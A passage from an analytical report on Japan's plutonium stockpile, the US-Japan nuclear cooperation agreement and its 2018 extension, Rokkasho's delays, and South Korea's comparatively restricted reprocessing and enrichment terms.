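The first large shipment of plutonium under the 1988 terms was meant for Monju. The *Akatsuki Maru* left Cherbourg in November 1992 and reached Tokai in early January 1993 with about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium as oxide powder. About 1.1 tonnes of this was fissile, which is probably why some reports gave the figure as a ton. The ship sailed round the Cape of Good Hope and south of Australia without calling at a port, escorted by an armed Japanese coastguard vessel, the *Shikishima*. The two governments had described this kind of voyage in their 1988 guidelines for ships.

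Nobody attacked the ship, but several governments along the possible routes asked Japan to keep it out of their waters. Japan has since brought its plutonium home from Europe as finished MOX fuel, which is heavier and takes more work to turn into a weapon.

Monju started up in April 1994. In December 1995 sodium coolant leaked from a pipe and caught fire, and the operator concealed video of the damage. The reactor did not run again until May 2010. That August a refuelling device weighing about three tonnes fell into the reactor vessel, and regulators later found that the operator had skipped inspections of thousands of components. The government decided to scrap Monju in December 2016, after it had run for about 250 days in all.

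Japan's only other fast reactor is Joyo, a small experimental one that generates no electricity and has been idle since 2007. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *Announcement of Research and Development Purpose Plutonium Utilization Plan* (2026) puts the agency's research plutonium at about 3.6 tonnes, which it plans to use mainly in Joyo. Two months after announcing the plan, the agency postponed the reactor's restart for the second time, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again* (2026).

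None of this affected the American consent, because the 1988 agreement had no equivalent of the regular review of plutonium needs that Gerard Smith had proposed in 1980.

### Why ordinary reactors used so little

Without breeders, Japan had to rely on ordinary reactors to use its plutonium. The utilities planned to load MOX fuel into 16 to 18 of them, originally by 2010. But in 1999 it emerged that British Nuclear Fuels had falsified quality checks on MOX fuel for Takahama, and the fuel went back to Britain. In 2002 Tokyo Electric admitted hiding faults in its reactors, and the governors of Fukushima and Niigata withdrew their support for MOX. No Japanese utility used MOX fuel commercially until late 2009.

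Four reactors were using mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel when the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. One of them, the plant's unit 3, melted down. The Cabinet Office still lists the 210 kg of plutonium in that unit's fuel as loaded in Tokyo Electric's reactor cores.

Over the next fourteen months every Japanese reactor shut down, and each needed to pass a new safety review before restarting. In a September briefing on MOX fuel, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (2026) counted 15 restarted reactors, four of them equipped and licensed to burn MOX. The utilities aim to have at least 12 such reactors by March 2031.

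Not all of those four reactors are using new plutonium. Two are at Takahama, and the others are at Ikata and Genkai, whose owners have no unused MOX fuel in Japan. Nearly half of Japan's plutonium is in Britain, which announced the closure of its MOX factory in 2011 after the Fukushima accident had weakened Japanese demand. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), the government's advisory body on nuclear policy, expected Takahama to use about 0.7 tonnes of plutonium in each of the fiscal years starting in April 2026 and April 2027, and none the year after. No utility planned to use any at other power stations.

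Some finished fuel has no reactor ready for it. Chubu Electric holds 213 kg of plutonium in unused fuel, but World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reported in September that the company would withdraw its applications to restart two reactors, after an independent committee found that workers felt under pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data. The Oma reactor, which was supposed to run entirely on MOX, is also unfinished. In 2018 its owner postponed the planned opening to fiscal 2026, the third such delay (The Japan Times, 2018).

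### Rokkasho's 27 postponements

Japan's plans to separate plutonium also fell behind, which kept the surplus from growing further. The Japan Times (2018) reported that the Japan Atomic Energy Agency decided in 2014 to scrap the Tokai plant because meeting the safety rules adopted after Fukushima would have been too difficult.

The remaining plant, Rokkasho, can reprocess up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Construction began in 1993, and the owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel, first expected to finish by 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho reprocessing plant completion delayed again*. Tests with real spent fuel began in 2006 and yielded about 3.6 tonnes of plutonium, but they stalled because of trouble with the furnace that seals the most radioactive waste in glass. The company did not complete the glass-making tests until May 2013. By then the safety rules were changing, and in January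 2014 the company had to apply for approval under the new ones.

In August 2024 the company postponed completion for the 27th time, to the fiscal year ending in March 2027. One cause was the slow review of the ground model used to calculate how an earthquake would shake the plant, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024).

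In September 2026 the official deadline was still March 2027, but few of those involved seemed to expect the company to meet it. Aomori's governor had said in the spring that the plant "will definitely be delayed", according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The company finished explaining the design to the regulator on 8 June, more than six months late, and Kyodo News (2026) reported that the end of the review was not in sight. On 10 August a government-led committee asked the company to speed up work on a new, realistic schedule. The company was still preparing its amended application on 7 September, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's record of its meeting that day.

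Production would start some time after the plant is completed. In its provisional plan, Japan Nuclear Fuel (2026) expects to reprocess the first 70 tonnes of spent fuel between October 2027 and March 2028, recovering 0.6 tonnes of plutonium. It expects to reach 400 tonnes of spent fuel and 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year in fiscal 2030, when it would also begin making MOX fuel next door.

If Rokkasho opens on this schedule, the surplus will start growing again. The commission forecasts a stock of up to 45.0 tonnes in March 2029. The operator plans to add 0.7 and 3.2 tonnes in the following two years, which would bring the stock to 48.9 tonnes, above the 47.3-tonne ceiling that Japan adopted in 2018. To stay under it, the utilities would have to use at least 1.6 tonnes in those two years, more than twice what Takahama plans to load in fiscal 2026.

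At full capacity the plant would separate about 6.6 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the commission's calculation cited by Gensuikin (2026), an anti-nuclear campaign group. Reactors would have to take nine or ten loads the size of Takahama's every year just to keep the stock from growing. Operators also expect about four years to pass between recovering the plutonium and delivering the finished fuel, so some 26 tonnes would be waiting for use at any time. To stay under its ceiling, Japan would have to use or give up much of its plutonium in Europe before building up that much working stock, or run the plant well below capacity.

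### How much is under American consent

At the end of 2025, 150.1 of the 212.9 tonnes of plutonium in Japan, or about 70 per cent, came under the agreement with the United States, according to the Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's table of nuclear material by supplier agreement. The share was above 80 per cent in 1988, when Gary Milhollin predicted that it would gradually decline.

The other suppliers' shares cannot be added to the American share to get a total. Uranium mined in Canada and enriched in the United States can come under both countries' agreements, and the authority counts the resulting plutonium once under each, so the entries add up to about 377 tonnes, far more than Japan has. Material outside American control may still need another supplier's consent.

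The 70 per cent figure is also a poor guide to the American share of the separated stock, because about 95 per cent of the plutonium in the table is still inside spent fuel or reactor cores, and the table leaves out everything in Britain and France. A reasonable guess for the American share of the separated plutonium is 70 to 80 per cent, or about 31 to 36 tonnes, since much of the fuel sent to Europe dated from a time when Japan depended heavily on American enrichment. But some of the plutonium in Britain came from Japan's first power reactor, a British design that ran on natural uranium, and the official tables do not allow a firm figure.

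### What inspectors have found

The IAEA has found no diversion of plutonium in Japan. For 2025, its inspectors found no indication that anyone had diverted declared nuclear material, and no indication of undeclared material or activities. The agency therefore concluded, in findings that went to its board in June 2026, that all nuclear material in Japan "remained in peaceful activities". Specialists call this the broader conclusion because it covers possible secret activities as well as the declared stock. It is based on the absence of such indications, and the agency does not claim to have measured every kilogram.

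In 2025, measured plutonium was 3.2 kg below the records at the reprocessing plants and 0.5 kg above them at the fuel factory. Both differences are smaller than a significant quantity, but the plants were idle, so there was little to measure.

Working plants have had large discrepancies in plutonium accounting, as critics warned in 1988. By 1994 about 70 kg of plutonium, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up inside equipment at a fuel factory in Tokai, and the operator had to clean and partly dismantle the equipment to recover it. In 2003 the government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg over 25 years. It later attributed most of this to radioactive decay and plutonium lost in waste, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Neither case produced evidence of theft or diversion, but both took years to resolve, much longer than the few weeks a prepared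 state might need to make a bomb.

### Could Japan build a bomb quickly?

Japan's plutonium stock is only part of its latent weapons capability, though commentators often treat it as the whole. A usable weapon also requires several other things, and Japan has some of them to a much greater degree than others.

| | What Japan has | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium at home, more than 1,200 significant quantities | To separate it from uranium and turn it into metal |
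| Skills | Long experience of plutonium chemistry, precision engineering and computer modelling | Experience of designing and testing nuclear explosives |
| Facilities | Fuel factories, laboratories and two reprocessing plants, neither operating | Plants to make and assemble weapon parts, and perhaps a test site |
| Delivery | Combat aircraft and solid-fuel space rockets | A compact, rugged warhead, a military re-entry vehicle and secure bases |
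| Political will | Some politicians and officials who value the option | A decision to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and override Japanese law, at great risk to the American alliance |

Obtaining material is the smallest of these obstacles. About 7 tonnes of the plutonium in Japan is in MOX powder or a similar form, as raw material or partly made fuel, and a competent chemist could separate out the uranium. Nearly all of it is reactor-grade. In 2016 Japan sent 331 kg of plutonium from a research facility to the United States, including much of its best weapons material. Ota writes that the Obama administration had pressed for the transfer because it worried about security at the site.

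Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon differ mostly because they make different assumptions about the remaining steps. In 2006 the newspaper Sankei Shimbun reported that an internal government study had concluded that a prototype warhead would take at least three to five years. The study reportedly assumed that Japan would build a special reactor to make purer plutonium, in which case the existing stock would save hardly any time. A government willing to use reactor-grade material could skip the reactor and move faster, though it would still have to build workshops, design the weapon and find a way to deliver the weapon.

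### A deliberate hedge or an energy policy that nobody can stop

Some scholars and officials believe Japan keeps its plutonium programme partly as a hedge, so that it could build a bomb if the American alliance failed. The political scientist Ariel Levite, who helped popularise the idea of nuclear hedging in 2002, treated Japan as the leading example. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper recommended that Japan forgo nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said that nuclear power served as a tacit deterrent because it would let Japan make a warhead fairly quickly.

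The plainest statement about the consent came in 2014, when an unnamed Japanese official told Ota that Japan would never make a nuclear weapon, but that "having potential nuclear capability is so important" because of China and North Korea. He called the advance consent the "real bedrock" of the alliance and said he had told an American counterpart the same thing the day before. He may have been exaggerating the consent's importance to Japan in order to protect it. Even so, the remark shows that at least one senior official linked the consent to security as well as energy.

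Others explain the programme by energy policy and local politics. The idea for it predates any plausible hedge against Chinese or North Korean nuclear weapons. Yoshinori Ihara, the official who drafted Japan's first nuclear programme in 1956, had trained at an American laboratory and seen an American reprocessing plant. He told Ota that Japan wanted to get as much energy as possible from uranium because it had few resources of its own, and he linked this to the oil shortage before the Pacific War.

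That reasoning has weakened as breeders have failed, but spent fuel now gives the utilities a more immediate reason to continue. Aomori prefecture agreed to host Rokkasho in April 1985, less than nine months after the industry asked. An industrial development scheme in the area had failed and it wanted investment, while the utilities wanted somewhere to send their waste. Asaishi (2026), who leads the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the plant, argues that the site suited everyone politically and that its physical suitability was an afterthought.

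Aomori accepted the fuel for reprocessing and did not agree to keep it permanently. Under a 1998 memorandum with the prefecture and the village, Japan Nuclear Fuel must take steps, including removing the fuel, if reprocessing becomes seriously difficult. Rokkasho's storage pool holds 2,968 tonnes and is almost full. Sending all of it back would raise storage at the power stations from about 78 to 92 per cent of capacity, based on the energy agency's figures for March 2026. The stations have enough combined space, but not every station has room for the fuel it sent. Takahama and Oi are already at about 90 per cent, and the pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, will be full within about five years, according to *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi, 2026).

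A utility with full pools eventually has to stop its reactors, so it has reason to support Rokkasho even if it expects to lose money on plutonium. Kansai Electric has promised Fukui prefecture, where its reactors are located, that it will move spent fuel elsewhere. According to its June progress report to the prefecture (Kansai Electric 2026), it is relying on sending fuel to Rokkasho, to an interim store due to open around 2030, and to France for research on reprocessing used MOX fuel. Only about 20 of the roughly 400 tonnes planned for France are used MOX, and Matsukubo thinks the main purpose of the shipments is to empty the pools.

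Past spending makes Rokkasho harder to cancel, though it does not justify finishing the plant. If the plant were cancelled, the companies would have to write off their investment, and the government would have to admit that it had nowhere else to send the fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) reported that the plant's projected cost rose again in 2025, partly because the latest delay added years of maintenance.

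The two explanations are compatible, but energy and local politics account for more of what Japan did. A government that mainly wanted a weapons option would have had little use for a plant as large as Rokkasho, since Tokai could separate enough plutonium for many bombs a year. It also would not have left more than three-quarters of its plutonium in Europe, or let safety reviews and disputes with local governments delay the programme for decades. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in 2011 that so many Japanese institutions can block nuclear policy that a secret or sudden move towards a bomb would be very hard. The hedging argument explains only why some officials are reluctant to give up a programme whose economic case has become so weak.

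### What the consent added

Japan's latent capability dates from the start of reprocessing at Tokai in 1977, so the consent did not create it. The United States had granted every earlier request, and even without the consent it would probably have approved many of the later shipments to Europe case by case. The companies had chosen the site for Rokkasho three years before the agreement took effect.

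Without the consent, the companies would have risked another dispute like the one over Tokai, and it is unclear whether they would still have built the Rokkasho plant. The plutonium separated in the plant's tests makes up more than a third of what Japan now holds at home.

Without the advance consent, American officials would at times have had to ask why Japan needed more plutonium. After the Monju accident, and again after Fukushima, they could have approved less reprocessing until Japan had reactors ready to use the plutonium. Under the consent, they could still raise the matter diplomatically, but Japan did not need their approval for its contractors in Europe to continue reprocessing.

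If Japan tried to build a bomb, the form of consent would matter much less, because diverting plutonium would break the agreement whether the United States had approved the reprocessing in advance or case by case. The United States could then forbid further reprocessing by suspending its consent, but this would not remove the 9.9 tonnes of plutonium already in Japan.

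## The automatic extension of 2018

For its first thirty years, the advance consent was hard to withdraw. The United States could suspend it only in extreme circumstances, and could end the agreement only after a breach or another serious act by Japan. Since July 2018, either government has been able to end the agreement, and the consent with it, on six months' written notice without giving a reason.

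The thirty-year term ended on 16 July 2018, but the agreement stayed in force because Article 16 of the *Agreement for Cooperation* provided that it would continue until one side ended it. Nobody had signed a renewal and Congress had not voted, although news reports the next day said the two countries had extended their pact. Congress had reviewed Article 16 with the rest of the text in 1988, so the administration had nothing new to submit.

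The extension left Japan's permissions unchanged but made them much less certain. The United States could now end the agreement on six months' notice, but Rokkasho's plutonium would take about four years to become finished fuel, so a termination could take effect while several years' output was still being processed.

### Why neither government reopened the text

In 2014 Endo, the former negotiator, described three options for Japan. It could let the agreement run on under Article 16, ask the United States to extend the same text for another 20 or 30 years, or negotiate a new agreement. He advised against seeking a new agreement because the existing one already suited Japan. A fixed extension appealed to him most, since under Article 16 either country could give notice to end the agreement at any time. But an extension would have needed approval from Japan's parliament, and Congress would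 have had up to 90 days of session to reject it.

Endo doubted that Japan could count on Congress. American officials and experts had begun to complain that Japan's plutonium stock was large and was not shrinking. The United States was also taking a hard line on reprocessing elsewhere and found the Japanese exception hard to explain. In the 1980s the friendship between Reagan and Nakasone had helped to overcome similar American doubts, and Endo did not expect another like it. Japan chose to keep a consent that the United States might end at any time rather than risk a review in which Congress might attach conditions.

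To end the agreement in July 2018, either government had to give notice by mid-January. In September 2017 a State Department spokesperson said the administration did not intend to end or renegotiate it, according to Nikkei Asian Review's *US to renew nuclear pact with Japan* (2017). The next month Dan Brouillette, the Deputy Energy Secretary, told reporters in Tokyo that he saw no reason to renegotiate it, as Nikkei Asian Review's *US to extend nuclear cooperation deal with Japan* reported. In January 2018 the State Department repeated that it would neither cancel the agreement nor seek a new one.

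Nikkei Asian Review's *Japan and US to extend civilian nuclear pact* reported that senior Obama administration officials had expressed misgivings about Japan's plutonium, but it found no objections to Japanese reprocessing from the Trump administration. The United States also had a simpler reason to do nothing, though the officials did not mention it. Once the term ended, it could leave the agreement whenever it liked without offering Japan anything in return.

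### What termination would do

Article 16 lists the provisions that would outlast the agreement. In *Make US-Japanese nuclear cooperation stable again*, Gilinsky and Sokolski (2018) point out that the Implementing Agreement is not among them and that its advance consent lasts only as long as the main agreement.

| Part of the agreement | After termination |
|---|---|
| Consent requirements for storage, transfers abroad and reprocessing (Articles 3 to 5) | Continue |
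| Physical protection, peaceful use and safeguards (Articles 7 to 9) | Continue |
| Duty to arrange consent on a long-term basis (Article 11) | Continues |
| Right to demand material back after a breach (Article 12) | Continues |
| Advance consent and the lists of facilities (Implementing Agreement) | End |
| Framework for supplying fuel, reactors and services (most of Article 2) | Ends |

If the United States gave notice on 1 March, then from 1 September Japan would need separate American approval to reprocess any fuel covered by the agreement or to make the separated plutonium into MOX fuel. Reactors could keep burning the MOX fuel already in them, because irradiation needs no consent. The United States could not demand its material back merely because the agreement had ended. But if Japan kept reprocessing without approval, it would breach Article 5, and the United States could then invoke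 Article 12.

Both governments have the same right to give notice, but it is much less useful to Japan. If Japan ended the agreement, it would lose the advance consent and still need American approval for reprocessing. Buying fuel elsewhere would reduce this need only slowly. Endo noted that even if Japan one day imported all its enriched uranium from other countries, American controls would still apply to the fuel it had already used.

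Endo feared that losing the advance consent could end Japan's reprocessing programme, which could in turn end nuclear power in Japan. The fear for reprocessing is reasonable, since few companies would run a plant the size of Rokkasho on approvals that might not come, although Tokai did operate for a decade on limited permissions. Whether nuclear power would then end depends on whether the utilities could find somewhere else to put their spent fuel.

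Termination would also harm the United States. American law requires an agreement for major nuclear exports, so American companies could no longer sell reactors or fuel to Japan until the governments concluded a new one. Because Article 16 provides for ending the agreement as a whole, an administration that objected only to reprocessing would have to give up the rest of the agreement.

### What lawyers could dispute

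The duty in Article 11 to arrange long-term consent survives termination, so Japan could argue that the United States would have to replace the Implementing Agreement with something similar. Japan would have a fair case, because Article 11 would otherwise have little remaining effect. The United States could answer that the article survives only "to the extent applicable", and that the article has always required arrangements to be consistent with each country's national security. A new long-term consent would probably also have to pass the tests in section 131, which the State and Energy Departments last applied to the whole programme in 1987.

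The position of older fuel is less clear. Article 5 covers material transferred under the 1988 agreement. It applies to material supplied under the 1968 agreement only because of Article 13, which is not listed among the provisions that survive termination. Japan could claim that termination would release the older fuel, and the plutonium from it, from American control. The United States could reply that this material came permanently under the new rules in 1988, and that the drafters of a clause meant to preserve controls were unlikely to have meant to release so much plutonium by omitting Article 13 from the list.

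The American reading fits the purpose of the clause better, but it would leave Japan worse off than under a suspension. While the consent is suspended, Article 13 gives the United States only its narrower 1968 rights over the older fuel. If that limit lapsed and Article 5 still applied, the United States could refuse for any reason to let Japan reprocess the older fuel. The dispute would matter most for the plutonium in Europe. By Endo's chronology, Japan stopped sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing in 2001, so much of that fuel probably came from uranium supplied before 1988.

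If the lists of approved sites lapsed with the Implementing Agreement, the plutonium already in Japan would no longer be in an approved store, and it could not be moved anywhere else. The United States would almost certainly approve the existing stores, even if it refused consent to further reprocessing.

Japan could also appeal to the promise of non-interference in the 1987 minutes. Article 16 does not mention the minutes, but Japan could argue that they explain how to apply articles that do survive, and so last as long as those articles. It might add that Article 12 requires consultation before either side takes steps to terminate. That argument is weaker, since Article 12 deals with breaches and describes the consultation as a search for "corrective steps".

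The arbitration rule also survives, but either government could still refuse to arbitrate. While a dispute remained unresolved, the United States would have the advantage, because it could withhold the consent Japan needs to reprocess.

### The American request and Kono's warning

On 10 June 2018, two days before President Trump met Kim Jong-un in Singapore, the newspaper Nikkei reported that the United States had asked Japan to reduce its plutonium stock. American officials were reportedly worried that the stock would complicate their attempt to disarm North Korea. *Report on Third 'Plutonium Delegation' to US*, by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, repeats Nikkei's account and adds that Japan was expected to respond "in good faith".

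Journalists raised the request with Foreign Minister Taro Kono on 12 June, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Press Conference by Foreign Minister Archives June 2018* (2018). The following week Kono described nuclear cooperation with the United States as "unstable". CNIC thought he most probably meant the six months' notice. That fits his statement to reporters on 17 July that Japan had to reduce its plutonium to keep the pact stable. The Associated Press (2018) likewise wrote that the new terms made Japan's nuclear programme more susceptible to American policy.

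CNIC describes Kono as staunchly opposed to reprocessing, so he had his own reasons for stressing that the agreement was insecure.

### The case for stopping altogether

In late June, Victor Gilinsky, a former member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Henry Sokolski, who runs an American research group on non-proliferation, responded to Kono's remark. They argued that Japan should first stop its plutonium stock from growing, which meant not opening the Rokkasho reprocessing plant.

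Part of their argument repeated the 1988 dispute over timely warning. They thought the growth of Japan's plutonium stock had proved GAO right, and asked why the United States would want Japan to reduce the stock if it had not increased the risk of proliferation.

This last point is weaker than it looks, because a government might want an ally to hold less plutonium if the stock is awkward in talks with North Korea, even if it does not expect the ally to build a bomb. Gilinsky and Sokolski also put the stock at nearly 9,000 bombs' worth, which assumes about 5 kg per bomb. The IAEA defines a significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kg, so their 45 tonnes would be about 5,600 significant quantities.

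Gilinsky and Sokolski's newer argument was about cost. In the 1980s Japan could say that an American refusal of consent would cut it off from the breeder reactors that everyone expected to need. By 2018 the case for breeders had largely disappeared, and they argued that closing Rokkasho would save Japan a lot of money. They accepted that the decision was Japan's, but wanted the United States to oppose the plant openly as part of a campaign to end plutonium separation everywhere. Their economic argument was persuasive, but they did not address the spent fuel that Aomori had accepted only for reprocessing.

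The Japanese government, by contrast, regarded the surplus as something to manage and saw no need to give up reprocessing. In early July its Atomic Energy Commission endorsed a white paper under which recycling would continue but plants would extract as little plutonium as possible, according to the Associated Press (2018). Officials at the reprocessing facilities said that safeguards and close monitoring removed any risk of proliferation, which is a stronger claim than the IAEA itself makes.

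### The principles of 31 July

Two weeks after the thirty-year term ended, the government published its policy on the surplus in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Basic Principles on Japan's Utilization of Plutonium* (2018). The document opens by promising that Japan "will reduce the size of its plutonium stockpile". Five measures follow:

- The government will approve only as much reprocessing as ordinary reactors need for MOX fuel, and will check that they use the fuel in good time.
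- Operators must balance supply and demand, and keep the plutonium waiting between reprocessing and use to the minimum their plants need.
- Utilities will cooperate to reduce the stock held overseas.
- Where research plutonium has no concrete and immediate use, its owner will consider all options, including disposal.
- Japan will expand storage for spent fuel.

The first measure is the most important, because the industry ministry could already approve or refuse reprocessing plans under a Japanese law. In 1980 Gerard Smith had wanted an agreement between the United States and Japan that linked Japan's separation of plutonium to its needs. Japan now adopted a similar link on its own and could change it unilaterally.

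In *Japan's new policy on its plutonium stockpile* (2018), Tatsujiro Suzuki, a former vice-chairman of the commission, and Takubo welcomed the principles but doubted that they would work. They pointed out that the ministry could slow down reprocessing but had no legal power to make reactors burn plutonium faster. The commission had also not said how much plutonium counted as the necessary minimum, which left operators room to justify a large working stock.

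Suzuki and Takubo estimated that the four reactors then able to burn MOX could use about two tonnes of plutonium a year. At that rate, Japan would need some ten years to use up the 15.5 tonnes in France, and only if utilities without suitable reactors handed their share to those that had them. The government could order such transfers. Britain held another 21.2 tonnes but had no factory to make it into fuel. British authorities had offered to take ownership of foreign plutonium, and had already done so for 8.5 tonnes, but the principles did not mention the offer.

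### Whether 47 tonnes is a ceiling

The principles state that, "based upon the realization of the following measures", the stock "is not to increase from the current level", but they give no figure in tonnes. On the same day the commission published the latest total, 47.3 tonnes at the end of 2017, which readers took as the limit. The Associated Press called it a cap in *Japan pledges to reduce plutonium, but doesn't say how*, while noting that Japan had set no timetable or targets for the reduction.

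Japan's promise not to let its plutonium stock rise above the 2018 level is best understood as a political commitment. It depends on other measures succeeding, and the document sets no penalty for breaking it. Because Japan made the promise in a statement of its own policy, breaking it would not breach the agreement with the United States.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission has also left room for the plutonium stock to grow below the ceiling. When it reviewed the industry's plans in March 2026, it accepted that plutonium waiting to be made into fuel would raise the stock for a time once Rokkasho opened. It asked the companies to show that the stock could be expected to fall later. It did not compare the forecast of 45.0 tonnes with any fixed limit, and it could only "strongly request" that operators use more plutonium.

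### Whether American pressure worked

The timing suggests that the American request had some effect. Within eight weeks of the Nikkei report, Japan had put the reduction into its national energy plan, the white paper and the principles. The energy plan referred to American calls for a smaller stock, according to NucNet (2018).

But Japan had been moving this way before June. The Japan Times (2017) reported that in October 2017 the commission already expected the stock to fall in the long term. By then, State Department officials had said they would leave the agreement alone. China had also been pressing Japan, according to a Reuters report cited by the National Security Archive (2018), which adds that Kono played a key part in the change. The United States probably led Japan to make its promise earlier and more firmly than it otherwise would have, but it was probably not the only cause.

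By the end of 2025 the stock had fallen by only about three tonnes, and Japan was still trying to open Rokkasho. American pressure had produced a more definite result in 2016, when Japan gave up 331 kg of research plutonium. That request concerned particular material at one site, and Japan could meet it without changing its energy policy. The 2018 request, as reported, included no amount or date, and neither did the promise Japan made in response.

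The United States used no legal right to get either result. In 2018, though, it had the right to end the agreement, so Kono could tell other ministers and the utilities that the consent was no longer secure, whether or not an American official had threatened to withdraw it. This kind of influence depended on people in Japan who already wanted a smaller stock. CNIC reached a similar conclusion after its delegation visited the offices of 14 members of Congress, 12 of them Democrats. Staff there shared its concerns, but its American allies told it that a real change of policy would have to come from Japan.

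The United States would find it hard to make a credible threat to terminate the agreement over a few tonnes of plutonium, because termination would put the whole nuclear relationship at risk. The threat might be more believable if Rokkasho opened and Japan's plutonium stock rose past its 2018 level with no reactors ready to use it. Japan would still not have broken the agreement, but the United States would no longer need a breach or an extreme event to act, and Japan would have six months to negotiate.

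## South Korea and the unequal terms given to American partners

In the 1980s, the Defense Department feared that South Korea would demand the same treatment as Japan, and South Korea later did. It asked for advance consent in negotiations that began in 2010, accepted an agreement without most of it in 2015, and was asking again in 2026. By then South Koreans could also compare their terms with those of Saudi Arabia, for which the United States had opened a possible path to uranium enrichment.

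### What each partner may do

The table covers enrichment as well as reprocessing because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Each agreement's terms apply only to the material and equipment that come under it.

| Partner | Reprocessing | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1988 | Advance consent for listed plants in Japan, Britain and France | No American consent needed below 20 per cent |
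| EURATOM, 1996 | Advance consent for listed plants in its peaceful programme | No further consent needed up to 20 per cent |
| India, 2008 | Consent for new national plants under IAEA safeguards, with procedures agreed in 2010 | No further consent needed up to 20 per cent |
| South Korea, 2015 | Advance consent to send spent fuel abroad and to carry out some early steps at home; anything more needs a new agreement | Below 20 per cent, but only after consultation and a written agreement |
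| United Arab Emirates, 2009 | Given up | Given up |
| Saudi Arabia, signed in 2026 | American consent needed, none given | None allowed yet; possible after a two-year study and a written agreement |

EURATOM's agreement completed the exchange Reagan had proposed in 1982 by giving the United States a consent right and approving EURATOM's existing programme. India obtained consent although it has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its 1974 nuclear explosion had prompted the law that made such consent hard to get, and Congress passed a special act in 2006 to allow the cooperation.

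The Emirates accepted what American officials call the gold standard, a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. Members of Congress usually add a second condition, the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access to places where a state has declared no nuclear material. Only two of the 26 agreements now in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

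Japan is not the only state without nuclear weapons that may legally reprocess, though newspapers often report that it is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid reprocessing, and the United States has also given its consent to EURATOM, most of whose members have no nuclear weapons. Belgium hosted a reprocessing plant until 1974, and West Germany ran a pilot plant at Karlsruhe until 1990. German utilities abandoned a commercial plant at Wackersdorf in 1989 because of its cost and years of protests, without any American refusal.

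Japan is the only state without nuclear weapons to have built a reprocessing plant as large as Rokkasho, and the only one with its own American advance consent for reprocessing on its territory. But it was not reprocessing in 2026, because Tokai had closed and Rokkasho had not opened.

Japan is less unusual in enriching uranium than in reprocessing. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a count by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, of 14 countries enriching uranium, nine with nuclear weapons and five without. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil are among the countries without nuclear weapons that have enrichment plants.

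South Korea's complaint still holds after these corrections. Japan may enrich American-supplied uranium to just under 20 per cent without asking for American consent, while South Korea needs a written agreement to enrich it at all.

### The weapons effort and the 1992 declaration

South Korea's nuclear industry began with American help. In the 1970s President Park Chung-hee, who feared North Korea and the possible withdrawal of American troops, explored building a nuclear bomb. *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era* (Orta, 2026) describes how South Korea tried to buy sensitive technology abroad and how the United States threatened to cut civil nuclear cooperation to stop it. The main planned purchase was a French reprocessing plant, which South Korea gave up in early 1976, several months after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

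South Korean scientists later carried out small experiments without telling the IAEA. In 1982 they separated less than a gram of plutonium, and in 2000 they used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. South Korea disclosed this work in 2004, the year it brought the Additional Protocol into force. The quantities were thousands of times too small for a weapon. The IAEA's board did not refer the case to the UN Security Council, but it treated the failure to report as serious.

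In 1992 the two Koreas declared that neither would possess reprocessing or enrichment facilities. North Korea broke the promise repeatedly and now has nuclear weapons made with both technologies. South Korea has built neither kind of plant. During the talks of 2010 to 2015, American officials still valued the declaration as a standard North Korea could return to if it ever agreed to disarm. If South Korea had built either kind of plant, no one could have claimed that the declaration was still in force.

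### What South Korea received in 2015

The 1974 agreement was due to expire in March 2014. The two governments could not agree on enrichment and reprocessing in time, so Congress passed a law extending it for two years. The governments signed the new agreement in June 2015, and it took effect on 25 November after what AFP's *S. Korea, US ratify new civilian nuclear pact* (2015) called four and a half years of intense negotiations.

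The United States kept its consent rights over storage, transfers, enrichment and reprocessing, but it gave South Korea some advance consent, which South Korean newspapers often leave out when they compare the country with Japan. *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Nikitin and Holt, 2015) says that South Korea may send American-controlled spent fuel abroad for reprocessing into MOX fuel. Sweden, Norway and Finland received similar permission in the 1980s. South Korea had no plans to use its permission. The agreement also makes it easier for South Korean companies to re-export American equipment and fresh low-enriched uranium to approved countries, which helps them sell reactors.

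The other advance consent concerns pyroprocessing, which treats spent fuel with heat and electricity. South Korea has been developing it since 1997. In the process South Korea has studied, operators first convert the spent fuel from oxide to metal in a bath of molten salt, then pass a current through the metal in a second bath. Most of the uranium collects on one electrode, and the plutonium collects on another with neptunium, americium, curium and some remaining fission products. A factory could make this mixture into fuel for fast reactors, which would use up elements that would otherwise stay dangerous in waste for many thousands of years.

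South Korean scientists argue that the process cannot yield pure plutonium, but a government could treat the resulting mixture further in a suitable plant. The argument for coprocessing at Tokai has the same weakness. The other elements in the mixture make it hotter and more radioactive, which would hinder a thief more than a state with shielded laboratories.

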